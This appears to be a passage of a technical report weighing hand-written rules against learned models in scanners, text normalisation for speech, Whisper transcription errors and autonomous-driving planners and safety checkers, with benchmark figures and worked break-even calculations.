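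Xerox (2013) told customers on 13 August that character substitution was unlikely for normal office documents at the factory settings, and promised a software patch. By then, the user had reproduced the fault at the recommended compression setting and a higher resolution than Xerox advised. According to the user, Xerox confirmed that the bug was eight years old and could occur in all compression modes. It affected hundreds of thousands of machines. A notice in the settings menu and passages in the 300-page manual had warned that characters might change, but the support staff the user first contacted didn't know this.

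A second reader would not have helped. The error occurred before either reader saw the page, so both would have read the same clear 85, which is a correlated failure. Comparing the numbers exposed the errors. One room was plainly larger than its neighbour, and the cost table was in ascending order until the 85 interrupted it. An invoice total or a check digit could have exposed them in the same way, since changing a 6 to an 8 in a passport number always changes the check digit calculated from it. A drug dose on a scanned prescription may have no other number to check it against.

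On 22 August 2013, Xerox began releasing software patches that removed the pattern matching entirely. Nobody can repair the files the scanners had already produced, because the original image patches are gone. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security ruled out JBIG2 for archiving.

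## Speech: do fixed grammars prevent the worst errors?

A text-to-speech program can't pronounce "3 cm" until some component has turned it into "three centimetres". Engineers call this step text normalisation, and it also covers dates, prices, phone numbers and abbreviations. Rules are easier to apply here than in document reading, because a text normaliser receives the exact characters, while a passport checker works from characters that a model may have misread. A rule can therefore list the sensible readings of the text. The dispute is about whether a rule that forbids the worst readings also forbids some good ones and lowers the average quality.

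Word error rate, a common measure based on the number of wrong words, can give the same score to errors that do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a text says that a road is 45 km long. If the software says "the road is forty five kilometer long", listeners notice the bad grammar and still understand. If it says "the road is thirty five kilometers long", they get the wrong distance with no hint that anything went wrong, which researchers call an unrecoverable error. Both sentences have the same word error rate because each has one wrong word in seven.

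### Listing the readings and choosing one

A finite-state grammar is a network of states joined by arrows. Each arrow reads some characters and writes some words, and the grammar allows a reading only if a path of arrows leads from the start to an end state. For "3 cm", one arrow reads the digit and writes "three", and the next arrows read "cm" and write either "centimeter" or "centimeters". No arrow turns "cm" into "kilometers", so the grammar can't produce "three kilometers", however highly a neural model scores it.

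A grammar alone struggles when several readings are possible and only the rest of the sentence shows which one fits. *Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization* uses the sentence "The train leaves on 1/4" to show how a language model can make the choice:

1. The grammar lists "January fourth", "one quarter" and "one divided by four", each at a cost of 1. It also lists "one/four" at a cost of 4, because that option leaves the slash unread.
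2. The software drops every option that costs more than 0.2 above the cheapest, which removes "one/four".
3. A language model scores the sentence with each remaining option in it, by hiding one word at a time and measuring how well the other words predict it.
4. The option with the best score, "January fourth", goes to the speech synthesiser.

On 231 deliberately ambiguous sentences, this hybrid got 94% right, compared with 69% for a grammar that always gives a single reading and 55% for a neural model that writes its own readings. The neural model's errors included a train leaving "on one quarter" and 10001 read as "one hundred thousand one".

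On a standard set of 7,551 Wikipedia sentences, however, the neural model scored 99.07% and the hybrid 97.79%, a difference of about 97 more faulty sentences for the hybrid. The hybrid did worse because its grammar lacked rules for some formats, such as "75F" for a temperature. But the neural model had trained on 800,000 sentences from the same collection. On sentences from audiobooks, it scored only 90.4%, against 99.0% for the hybrid. In these two tests, the grammar therefore reduced accuracy only on text like the neural model's training data.

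In another design, the neural model writes the reading word by word and the grammar removes the words it doesn't allow. *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (Zhang, Sproat and colleagues, 2019) shows that the order of scoring and removal matters. Suppose that, for "123", the model gives "one two three" and "one twenty three" a probability of 0.4 each, then a probability of 0.5 that the first reading is complete and 0.9 that the second is. The products are 0.2 and 0.36, so "one twenty three" wins. But suppose the software first removes the forbidden words and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Only the end of the reading can follow either option, so both get a probability of 1 for stopping, and they tie. The model's preference is lost even though the model and the grammar each work as intended, which is the kind of interface fault the cautious camp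 expects. Scoring before removing the forbidden words avoids it.

### A small gain on average, all of it in the worst errors

Zhang, Sproat and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia text that Kestrel, Google's hand-built normaliser, had converted into words. The best models did very well on average but occasionally read "3 cm" as "three kilometers". The researchers suspect that the training data held too few examples of some expressions and that the surrounding words can mislead a model. For example, almost every date in Wikipedia has a four-digit year, so a model might read "April 12, 908" as a date in 1908.

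Their remedy was a covering grammar, which lists the reasonable readings of an expression without trying to pick the right one. It is much smaller than Kestrel's grammars, and software can learn most of it from examples. They tested it on 540,000 words and symbols whose readings people had corrected. The neural model's readings differed from the corrected ones 4,410 times without the grammar and 4,330 times with it. That is a reduction of only about 2%, but all 80 of the differences removed were unrecoverable errors, such as reading "e90 million" as "ninety million dollars".

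The grammar also introduces some errors. When it applied to English text, it ruled out the reference reading in about 1% of cases. In one Russian test, it lowered accuracy on telephone numbers from 95.5% to 93.4%. It helped most with expressions unlike the training data. In a test where units were often written out in full, it raised accuracy on English measurements from 73.3% to 88.5%.

Many words fall outside the grammar, so it cannot check how the neural model reads them. The model read the Roman numeral II as "the third" and, in a rare case, the word "but" as "Sunday". *NeMo Inverse Text Normalization* (Zhang, Bakhturina and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as the weakness of such hybrids. The worst errors of these systems still depend on how much the grammar covers.

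Kestrel, Google's rule-based system, never makes serious errors like "Sunday", but it makes more errors overall than the neural system. After Zhang, Sproat and colleagues excluded cases in which the reference was wrong or the model's reading was acceptable, their neural system had 1,536 errors left. They estimated about 3,600 for Kestrel on the same text.

### Sproat's challenge and the break-even point

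In 2022, Richard Sproat's *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting* challenged researchers to show that a purely neural system could normalise text without unrecoverable errors. He argued that more data would not be enough, because even thousands of examples had not guaranteed that a model learned to read numbers. A typical error was off by a power of ten, such as reading 100,000 as "ten thousand". He thought the rarity of such errors made them worse, because nobody could predict when one would occur. Sproat admitted that finite-state grammars had not removed every unrecoverable error either, but engineers knew how to extend the grammars. He also expected neural methods to succeed eventually.

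Zhang, Bartley and colleagues (2023), at NVIDIA and the City University of New York, replied within two years in *A Chat About Boring Problems*. They gave GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, 28 example sentences that covered each kind of expression at least twice. The model answered 20 times for every test sentence, and they kept the most common answer. They compared the results with Kestrel's on the same 7,551 Wikipedia sentences. A program removed harmless differences, such as "August fourth" for "the fourth of August", and people judged the remaining 540 cases by hand.

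GPT-4 made 108 errors, 9 of them unrecoverable, while Kestrel made 174, only 1 of them unrecoverable. If an ordinary error counts as 1 and an unrecoverable error as w, GPT-4's total harm is 99 + 9w and Kestrel's is 173 + w. These are equal when w is about 9, so Kestrel is the better system only if an unrecoverable error is more than about 9 times as bad as an ordinary one.

| Harm of an unrecoverable error, in ordinary errors | GPT-4's total | Kestrel's total |
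|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 174 |
| 5 | 144 | 178 |
| 9.25 | 182 | 182 |
| 20 | 279 | 193 |
| 100 | 999 | 273 |

For someone listening to an encyclopedia article, a wrong year may be less than nine times as bad as a clumsy phrase, which would make GPT-4 the better choice. A wrong drug dose or bank balance is surely far more than nine times as bad, so Kestrel is clearly the better choice there.

The break-even point depends on only ten unrecoverable errors, nine by GPT-4 and one by Kestrel, which vary widely in severity. GPT-4 read a catalogue number, 004913, as "four zero four nine one three", which turns the first zero into a four. It read "1893 - 94" as "eighteen ninety three ninety fourths", from which a listener could probably work out the years. Zhang, Bartley and colleagues count only three of GPT-4's nine errors as egregious. If the other six were ordinary errors, the break-even ratio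 would rise to 34. Kestrel read "9/11" as "nine elevenths", while GPT-4 read it correctly.

Zhang, Bartley and colleagues used Kestrel's own output as the reference, so they looked for its errors only where it differed from GPT-4. They therefore missed any mistake that both systems made, which makes both error totals too low and overstates GPT-4's lead of about 40% fewer errors. The break-even point doesn't change, because counting a shared mistake would add the same amount to both sides.

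Designers can also combine the two, and Zhang, Bartley and colleagues suggest adding some explicit filters to the language model. A grammar that stopped all nine of GPT-4's unrecoverable errors would be worth having if it introduced fewer than 9w ordinary errors, where w is how many times worse an unrecoverable error is than an ordinary one. If w is ten, that allows 90 new errors in 7,551 sentences. The *Shallow Fusion* grammar added about 97 on this test set, although with a different neural model. A grammar that is equally incomplete would roughly break even at a w of ten or eleven, and each rule that engineers add to it reduces the number of new errors.

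### Newer systems, on both sides

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer learned systems outperform rules by a wider margin on average. *PolyNorm* (Wong, Alshehri and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with the rules that Apple's assistant Siri used in production. In American English, GPT-4o had a word error rate of 4.28%, against 9.84% for the rules, and it did better than the rules in all eight languages tested. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than the rules in Lithuanian. The rules predated the test, and Apple had not tuned them to it. Some of their errors were mild, such as running together the letters of "CFR" in a legal reference.

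Spoken assistants need to answer quickly, so some systems start normalising before the sentence is finished. *StreamTN* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model for Chinese that does this. When it waited for four pieces of text, a delay of about a fifth of a second, it scored 0.894 on an accuracy measure for single characters, where 1 is perfect. A widely used rule toolkit with its default rules scored 0.785. The small model's score depended heavily on how long it waited, rising from 0.703 after one piece to 0.964 with the whole sentence.

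PolyNorm's word error rate and StreamTN's character score don't distinguish a wrong number from a wrong ending, so these results can't settle Sproat's challenge. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, came closest to settling it. They invented six languages with different ways of building number names, so that no model could have seen them in training. They gave Claude models a few dozen examples per language and asked for 500 unseen numbers in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly, but Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages.

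In the other two languages, Opus 4.8 differed from the reference because Li and Sproat's hand-written grammar was wrong. They had meant it to treat the multiplier "one" specially, as some West African languages do, but it also did this for every other multiplier that begins with the digit 1, such as 12 or 163. They had also left out a few examples that might have revealed this to the model. They conclude that Opus 4.8 performed the task perfectly and that the number-name problem is practically solved, at least within the bounds of their tests.

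This is a remarkable result from the person who set the challenge, but it covers only number names, without the dates, units and ambiguous sentences of real text. The size of the test also limits what it proves. A model that misreads one number in a thousand would have a 5% chance of getting 3,000 in a row right, and one that misreads one in 10,000 would have a 74% chance. A bank that reads out millions of balances would want to know which error rate its model has.

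Li and Sproat also had the models write a program for the number names and then run it, and Opus 4.8 succeeded this way too. A company could use a model like this to draft a grammar, have people test it and keep only the grammar in the product. The company would then have fixed rules without most of the labour that makes them expensive.

Hand-written rules also make unrecoverable errors. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) found that the rule toolkit WeText read the amount "$1,890.125375" as 1,890.1 dollars followed by the separate number 25,375. *Tha* (Yath, 2026) describes a new finite-state grammar for Khmer that reads 503.811 as 503,811, because Khmer often uses a dot to separate thousands. Yath knew of this problem and lets users switch the rule off.

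Tha also works in the opposite direction, from number words to digits. Yath ran it on 2,906 real sentences, and it changed 158, 153 of them correctly. In one of the five errors, it wrote a weight of 100 pounds as £100, because Khmer uses the same word for the currency and the weight. Yath suggests that a language model could choose between the grammar's readings while the grammar keeps the conversion exact, the same design as *Shallow Fusion*.

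Some developers would rather remove the normalisation step, partly because it adds a delay. In *Ready to Speak*, Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026) train language models to write text that a synthesiser can pronounce as it stands. This simplifies the product but removes the point at which a grammar could check anything. If a model writes "four dollars fifty" directly, a grammar has no "$4.50" to compare it with. Commercial systems still often keep the step. The text-to-speech company Rime runs a normalisation layer before its speech models, according to its *Text normalization*.

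### Recognisers that write words in silence

Rules are harder to apply to speech recognition, because nobody can list everything a speaker might say. A finite-state grammar of English would not stop Whisper from producing made-up sentences when the audio is silent, since those sentences are grammatical.

In a 2024 study that Zolkepli summarises, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia, through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38%, or about one in every 260 clips, were explicitly harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority. Invented text was more common for people who paused longer, as many people with aphasia do.

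OpenAI's decoding code for Whisper already contains hand-set thresholds to catch such errors. The code discards a stretch of audio as silent only if Whisper estimates a high probability that it contains no speech and the words Whisper produced for it have a low average probability. If the text is too repetitive or too improbable, the code makes Whisper try again with more randomness.

These checks use the model's own scores, so they share its errors. If Whisper outputs a fluent sentence that nobody spoke and assigns it a high probability, the checks keep it, even when the model also estimates a high probability of silence. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* found that invented text and repeated phrases still get through.

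A voice detector placed in front of Whisper is more independent, but detectors differ in what they classify as speech. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) ran three detectors on the same real-world recordings, and they put the share with speech at 8.5%, 12.9% and 20.0%. After the researchers muted everything that one detector, Silero, had marked as speech, Silero detected almost none, but the other two still reported 13.4% and 19.7%. Switching detectors may therefore more than double the amount of audio that reaches Whisper.

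The researchers cut the recordings into windows, and all three detectors found no speech in 138 of those windows. Whisper wrote words for 94.9% of these, about two words each on average. Nobody had labelled the recordings by hand, so a few of those words may actually have been spoken.

Detectors also miss voices. In *Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models* (2026), two trained listeners checked Silero's output on 120 music clips. Of the 30 clips in which Silero detected only a trace of voice, 10 contained singing it had missed, mostly faint backing vocals. Singing over instruments differs from speech in a quiet room, so the figure doesn't apply to a consulting room, but it shows that faint voices are the ones at risk of being missed.

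At the rates Koenecke and colleagues found, 10,000 clips would contain about 38 harmful inventions. Suppose a detector prevents 90% of them, or 34, but cuts real words out of one clip in 200, or 50 clips. It reduces total harm only if the average cut does less than about two-thirds as much harm as the average harmful invention. That is very likely in a casual voice memo, but less certain in a medical record, where the lost word might be the "no" in "no allergies".

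Other researchers change the model instead of filtering its input or output. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found patterns in Whisper's internal activity that go with invented text, and adjusted them while the model ran. With large-v3, the share of speech-free clips that produced text fell from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reduced inventions on non-speech audio by more than 80% without such a loss. These gains are bigger than most filters could offer without deleting speech, and they support the view that a better model can do what a rule would otherwise do. However, a recogniser that still produces text for about a quarter of speech-free clips also needs a detector.

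Comparing transcripts from two recognisers could expose some invented text, provided that they fail on different audio. Zolkepli points out that the popular models Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper learned from transcripts that Whisper produced, so they can inherit its faults. Distil-Whisper seems less prone to inventing text on long recordings, according to research that *Calm-Whisper* cites, but its training makes it a poor independent check on Whisper.

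These weaknesses matter most in patients' speech. *WhisperD* (2025) tested Whisper on people with dementia. Whisper returned nothing when they spoke too quietly and invented text when it failed to recognize their words. A voice detector can't prevent the invented text, because someone is speaking, and a stricter setting would drop more quiet speech. A doctor who reads the transcript may notice an invented sentence that makes no sense, but the transcript gives no sign of a missing remark. Someone therefore has to be able to check the recording.

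## Driving: do hand-written planners drive worse than learned ones?

Tesla and Wayve claim that hand-written code makes a car drive worse. Researchers can test this claim on the planner, the part that works out where the car should go next.

A planner takes in information about the car's surroundings, such as the positions of other cars, forecasts of their movement and the shape of the road. It outputs a trajectory, a list of positions for the car to reach over the next few seconds, which a controller turns into steering and braking. Because these inputs and outputs are well defined, researchers can swap a learned planner for a hand-written one without changing the rest of the system.

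### Replaying a log and driving in a simulator

The easiest test to run replays a recorded drive. At each moment the planner proposes a trajectory, and researchers measure how far it lies from the human driver's path. The recorded car follows the human's path whatever the planner proposes, so mistakes never build up. A planner that drifts 5 cm to the left every half-second shows a 5 cm error each time in the replay, but a car it was driving would be a metre off after ten seconds if nothing corrected the drift.

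In a closed-loop simulation, the simulator moves the car along the planner's proposed trajectory, and the planner's next input depends on where the car has ended up. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that log replay and closed-loop simulation can rank planners in opposite orders. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It scores 15-second scenes from 0 to 100 and usually gives a zero if the planner causes a collision. A small network that knew the lane's centreline and the car's own motion, but nothing about other road users, scored 86 in log replay and 54 in closed loop. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula more than twenty years old, scored 38 in log replay and 77 in closed loop.

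IDM sets the car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the car in front:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v₀ is the target speed, s\* is the gap to maintain, and people choose the constants a and δ. On an empty road the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks to s\*, the last term grows to 1 and the car starts to brake. The formula can't reproduce a human's exact path, so it does badly in log replay, but a car that follows it stays in its lane and keeps its distance.

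### Sixteen textbook planners on a learned system's perception

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests the end-to-end camp's claim quite directly. It uses UniAD, a 2023 driving system that processes camera images with learned modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning. Look kept the trained parameters of UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced only the planner. The sixteen replacements combine four standard ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing the car's motion along it.

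UniAD's own planner uses the internal features of the other modules. The textbook planners received only the modules' outputs, such as detected objects, forecasts and masks of the drivable area. If a hand-designed description leaves out what a planner most needs, the textbook planners should have done worse.

The test ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher and seven lower. The best reached 41.8, and it works in two stages:

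1. A search method called hybrid A\* finds a path around stationary obstacles, using only arcs that the car can steer.
2. An optimiser adjusts steering and speed over the next three seconds. It starts from several initial guesses and returns the lowest-cost solution that avoids every other car's forecast position.

UniAD's planner hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best textbook planner hit one in 13. The textbook planner also did much better against oncoming cars, scoring 30.3 on average to UniAD's 12.5. It did no better against cars that steer at the vehicle, scoring 12.9 to UniAD's 13.9. The textbook planner relies on UniAD's forecasts, which don't anticipate that such a car will turn, so it avoids the wrong place.

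In all, UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the learned planner was to blame for about one crash in six. In another 20, the textbook planner hit no car but didn't finish the route. In the remaining 131, both planners hit a car, and Look doesn't show whether perception or planning caused those crashes, because the study didn't run the planners on the simulator's true object positions.

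The gain of 9.8 points is also the best of sixteen attempts. The average gain was only about 1.5 points, although a second planner with the same optimiser gained nine. HUGSIM also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, so planners can more easily get around a standing car. On nuPlan, which does penalise it, the same planner scored 81.6, while a simpler one that followed the mapped route scored 90.0.

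WA-JEPA, a stronger learned system from 2026, averaged 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios. It beat the best textbook planner on the easy and medium scenarios but lost on the hard ones (30.6 against 34.8). Two other learned systems, DriveZero-Scale and TerraTransfer++, scored 48.7 and 54.7 with different versions of the simulator or its scenarios. Those scores are only roughly comparable, since UniAD's score alone ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across versions. The experiment is good evidence that a hand-written planner can beat a learned one that has richer information, but it is weak evidence of how a textbook planner would compare with the best learned planners of late 2026.

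### Rules, learning and both on nuPlan

Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Closed, which became the standard rule-based baseline on nuPlan. It combines five target speeds with three sideways offsets to get 15 candidate trajectories. It simulates each for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current speed and direction, then scores the results and drives the best one. If that trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard instead. On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scored 92 when the traffic reacted to the car, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72.

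Learned planners have since caught up. *CaRL* (2025) describes the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed on Val14 both when the surrounding traffic reacts and when it replays recorded movements. The planner learned by trial and reward, while most earlier learned planners imitated human drivers.

Rule-based planners have improved too. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, present RAD, a version of PDM-Closed that can change lanes and plan a new route at every step, and LAD, a planner built on a small language model. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, choose between a rule-based plan and a mainly learned one. All the scores in this table are for reacting traffic:

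| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 | 42 |
| Look's best on nuPlan | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 | – |
| RAD | Rules | 92.3 | 80.5 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 82.8 | 69.2 | 25 |
| LAD | Learned by imitation | 78.4 | 70.8 | 40 |
| CaRL | Learned by reward | 93.1 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | Combined | 92.9 | 82.0 | – |
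| Mosaic | Combined | 94.2 | – | 54 |

The two planners that only imitate people score lower than all three rule-based ones on Val14 and Test14-hard. Combined planners score highest on both sets, by less than two points. On interPlan, a set of 80 rare scenes such as crashed cars blocking the road, the rule-based RAD scores far higher than Mosaic. Adding LAD to RAD raises its score only from 72 to 74.

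PDM-Closed scores low on interPlan because it stops behind parked cars instead of overtaking them. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) found that it got past the parked car in only the easiest of ten overtaking scenes. Test14-hard consists of scenes chosen because PDM-Closed handled them badly. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many "hard" scenes only need a planner that can change lanes.

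### How far to trust the scores

PDM-Closed picks its trajectory with a scoring function that, as Dauner and colleagues write, "closely resembles the nuPlan evaluation metrics". This resemblance probably doesn't explain most of its score, because Look's planner uses its own costs and comes within two points. But Look tuned those costs against the official score on 84 training scenes. The learned planner CaRL was also fitted to the benchmark, with a reward that closely matches its metrics.

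The simulated traffic may also favour rule-based planners. nuPlan's reactive cars follow IDM, the same formula that PDM-Closed uses to propose its own speeds. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced these cars with learned traffic and found that the rule-based planners' advantage did not carry over.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested the hand-written planner PDM-Closed against a planner trained by reinforcement learning, using two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings. In randomly chosen scenes with IDM traffic, PDM-Closed scored 63.9 and the learned planner 58.1. In scenes chosen because the road users had to interact, PDM-Closed scored 24.1 and the learned planner 45.1. When the surrounding cars in those interactive scenes drove very cautiously, PDM-Closed fell to 8.4 and the learned planner to 40.1.

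Part of the gap between imitation-learned and rule-based planners comes from nuPlan's standard controller, which follows trajectories imprecisely. Ghosh and colleagues raised LAD's Val14 score from 78.4 to 82.5 by replacing only the controller. PDM-Closed loses less to this imprecision because it simulates the controller before choosing a trajectory.

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners built for nuPlan's original cities on 1,182 scenes, many full of pedestrians and cyclists, from four German cities and San Francisco. With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed's score fell from 92.8 to 48.1, CaRL's from 93.9 to 72.6 and Diffusion Planner's from 89.9 to 37.5.

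PDM-Closed covered only about half the distance that the human driver did, but it avoided causing a collision in 89.3% of scenes, the same share as CaRL. Diffusion Planner did so in 78.9%. The hand-written planner was thus about as safe as the best learned one but drove much more timidly. Timid driving matters commercially, and a car that stops in odd places can itself be a hazard. The researchers had relaxed several of nuPlan's limits for these scenes, because even the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the original ones.

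### Combining a learned planner with rules

When most companies still planned with rules, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) added a hand-written layer to a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving. The layer checked each trajectory for physical limits, traffic law and likely collisions, and replaced any that failed with the most similar one that passed. In simulation, collisions fell from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, while cases of the car falling well behind the human driver's pace rose from 214 to 277. By the report's earlier accounting, the layer reduces total harm unless one such delay does at least about 1.4 times as much harm as a collision.

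Mosaic puts the checker in front of two planners, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive, a learned planner whose output some rules already refine. At each step:

1. Both planners propose a trajectory.
2. A shared checker rejects any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps their present speed and direction.
3. A scoring formula picks the better of the remaining trajectories.
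4. If the checker has rejected both, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

On Val14, each planner alone with its original safety check caused 25 collisions, while Mosaic caused 16. The reduction came from Mosaic's checker, because the planners caused 15 and 17 collisions when each ran alone behind it, and both planners without any checker caused 40. Having two plans to choose from raised the score to 94.2, from 92.4 and 93.4 for the single planners behind the checker, but did not prevent any more collisions.

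Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 collisions and judged that ten were unavoidable because of faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that begin with the car already in a collision. If the same ten happened to every planner, avoidable collisions fell from 15 to 6.

Their figures also show that the two planners' failures are correlated. The checker rejected PDM-Closed's plan in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive's in 0.37%. If those rejections were independent, it would have rejected both in about 0.0017% of steps, but it rejected both in 0.12%, about 70 times as often. A car that suddenly turns across the road is a problem for both planners, and the checker judges both plans by the same forecast. Two planners are still useful, because when one plan failed, the other usually passed.

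Distelzweig and colleagues reversed the roles in the Simplex architecture. Their car follows the rule-based planner PDM-Closed until all 15 of its candidates score zero, then switches to the learned planner. In the interactive scenes with IDM traffic, the combination scored 57.1, better than either planner alone. This order makes sense for a rule-based planner that mostly fails by getting stuck, but it gives up Simplex's guarantee because nobody has verified the learned planner, which drives in the hardest cases.

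*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) leaves the planner unchanged and adds a guard that limits the final commands. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule uses the scene to set a limit on either the throttle and brake or the steering, and the guard replaces any command that breaks a limit with the nearest one that doesn't. For a red light, the guard uses the same stopping-distance formula as Mobileye's rule for following distance. With 20 metres left and braking of 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is 12.6 m/s (46 km/h), and a faster car has to brake.

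The guard was attached to TFv6, a leading end-to-end network, and tested in a simulator on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but one uses familiar objects and the other uses unfamiliar ones.

| Result | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success on unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
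| Unfamiliar routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Unfamiliar routes with driving below the minimum speed | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard helps most where the network is least reliable, but it causes delay, and the share of routes that ran out of time rose by five to eight percentage points. The success rates without the guard come from a public leaderboard and those with it from the researchers' own runs, so a small part of the difference may come from differences in set-up. The guard can't correct for a hazard that the perception system fails to report.

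### From simulators to real roads

Val14's 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds add up to less than five hours of driving. In that time PDM-Closed caused 25 collisions, or one every 11 minutes. The scenes are harder than average, but no benchmark of this size can rank systems whose worst failures should happen less than once in a million hours.

A simulator also simplifies driving. nuPlan gives the planner the true position of every object and a precise map, and its simulated car normally obeys commands exactly. When Canevaro and colleagues added strong, persistent errors to the steering and acceleration on Val14, planners that had scored about the same without them got very different scores. PDM-Closed fell from 92.8 to 70.5 and Diffusion Planner from 89.9 to 52.9, while CaRL fell only to 87.1.

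Rankings can even reverse on real hardware. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) cites an experiment that tested nine navigation models on a small robot and in a simulation of its laboratory built from scans. Success rates in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.18, and nine of the 36 pairs of models swapped order. That experiment used an indoor robot rather than a car, and simulators have improved since. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a driving model planned almost the same path from generated images as from real camera frames, with a median difference of 0.15 metres after four seconds, and made the same stop-or-go choice in 99% of frames. This is good evidence that the generated images are realistic enough, but it doesn't show that simulated road users behave realistically.

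Checks against real driving are still scarce. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) validated a faster benchmark on 83 planners, but compared it with nuPlan's simulator instead of real driving. Vitelli and colleagues tested their planner on more than 150 miles of San Francisco streets with safety drivers, and the rule-based layer was in control 7.9% of the time. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, about 0.7 collisions would be expected in 150 miles, so the drive was too short to confirm the simulation.

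*Sim2Val* (2025) compares simulation with road driving more systematically. It replayed the first two seconds of events from road tests of an end-to-end system, then let the simulator continue for eight more. Measures such as the car's distance from the lane centre agreed closely with the road tests. A simulator that passes this kind of check can run the same event with two different planners, which no road test can do. But the check covered ordinary events such as bends and stops, for which there is plenty of real driving to compare with. Crashes are much rarer, so there is less real data to check the simulator against.

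## Driving: can the checker see what the driving model missed?

Unlike a planner in nuPlan, a real car has to estimate the positions of other objects from its sensors. Any rule that checks the car's plans needs those positions too, and if it gets them from the same perception software as the planner, one mistake in that software affects both. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that shared failures can disable several safeguards at once, so developers have to test safeguards together as well as individually.

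In the earlier example, Mobileye's rule for following distance required a car at 20 m/s to stay at least 43 metres behind the car in front. Suppose the true gap is 40 metres, but the perception software reports 50. The rule compares 50 with 43 and accepts the plan, even though its code and proof are both correct. If the front car then brakes hard and the rear car behaves as badly as the formula allows, they collide at about 5 m/s (18 km/h).

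A margin can absorb errors of a known size. If the software never overstates a distance by more than a quarter, engineers can require a reported gap of 54 metres instead of 43, though the car will sometimes stay farther back than it needs to. A margin doesn't help if the software misses the front car altogether, because the rule then has no gap to test.

Testing a checker with the true positions of objects can make it look much better than it is. Suppose a driving model makes 100 harmful errors per million inputs, of which 60 are bad plans and 40 are missed objects. A checker that catches 90% of errors when it has the true positions will catch 54 of the bad plans. If it shares the model's perception, it will catch none of the 40 missed objects, so 46 errors will get through instead of the 10 expected from the test.

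*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) isolates the effect of perception in a simulator. With true positions, the car finished all 54 test scenarios safely. With a learned perception module and nothing else changed, it finished nine safely, and in the other 45 it hit the car in front or left its lane. Causes are often harder to separate, as they were for most of the collisions in Look's test of textbook planners.

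### A detector that only reports that something is there

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the geometric lidar detector that gives the checker its own view of the road. The paper reviewed four fatal crashes in which software was controlling the car and investigators had published a report. In three of them, the software failed to detect a lorry, trailer or crash barrier directly ahead.

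Their detector is simple because avoiding a collision takes less information than driving does. A path is safe if it stays out of the area that obstacles occupy, whether they are cows or sofas. The detector therefore needs to report only how far away an obstacle is and which line on the road the car must not cross. Reporting an obstacle as closer than it is only delays the car, but reporting it as farther away can cause a crash. In their tests, Bansal and colleagues counted an obstacle as detected only if the reported distance exceeded the true distance by no more than 10 centimetres plus 5%. A detector that meets this standard reports a 40-metre gap as 42.1 metres at most, so the 43-metre rule would have rejected the plan.

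The detector uses lidar and works through each vertical column of laser beams from the bottom up:

1. It assumes that the lowest beam hits the road.
2. It calculates the slope from each measured point to the next one up.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks that point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

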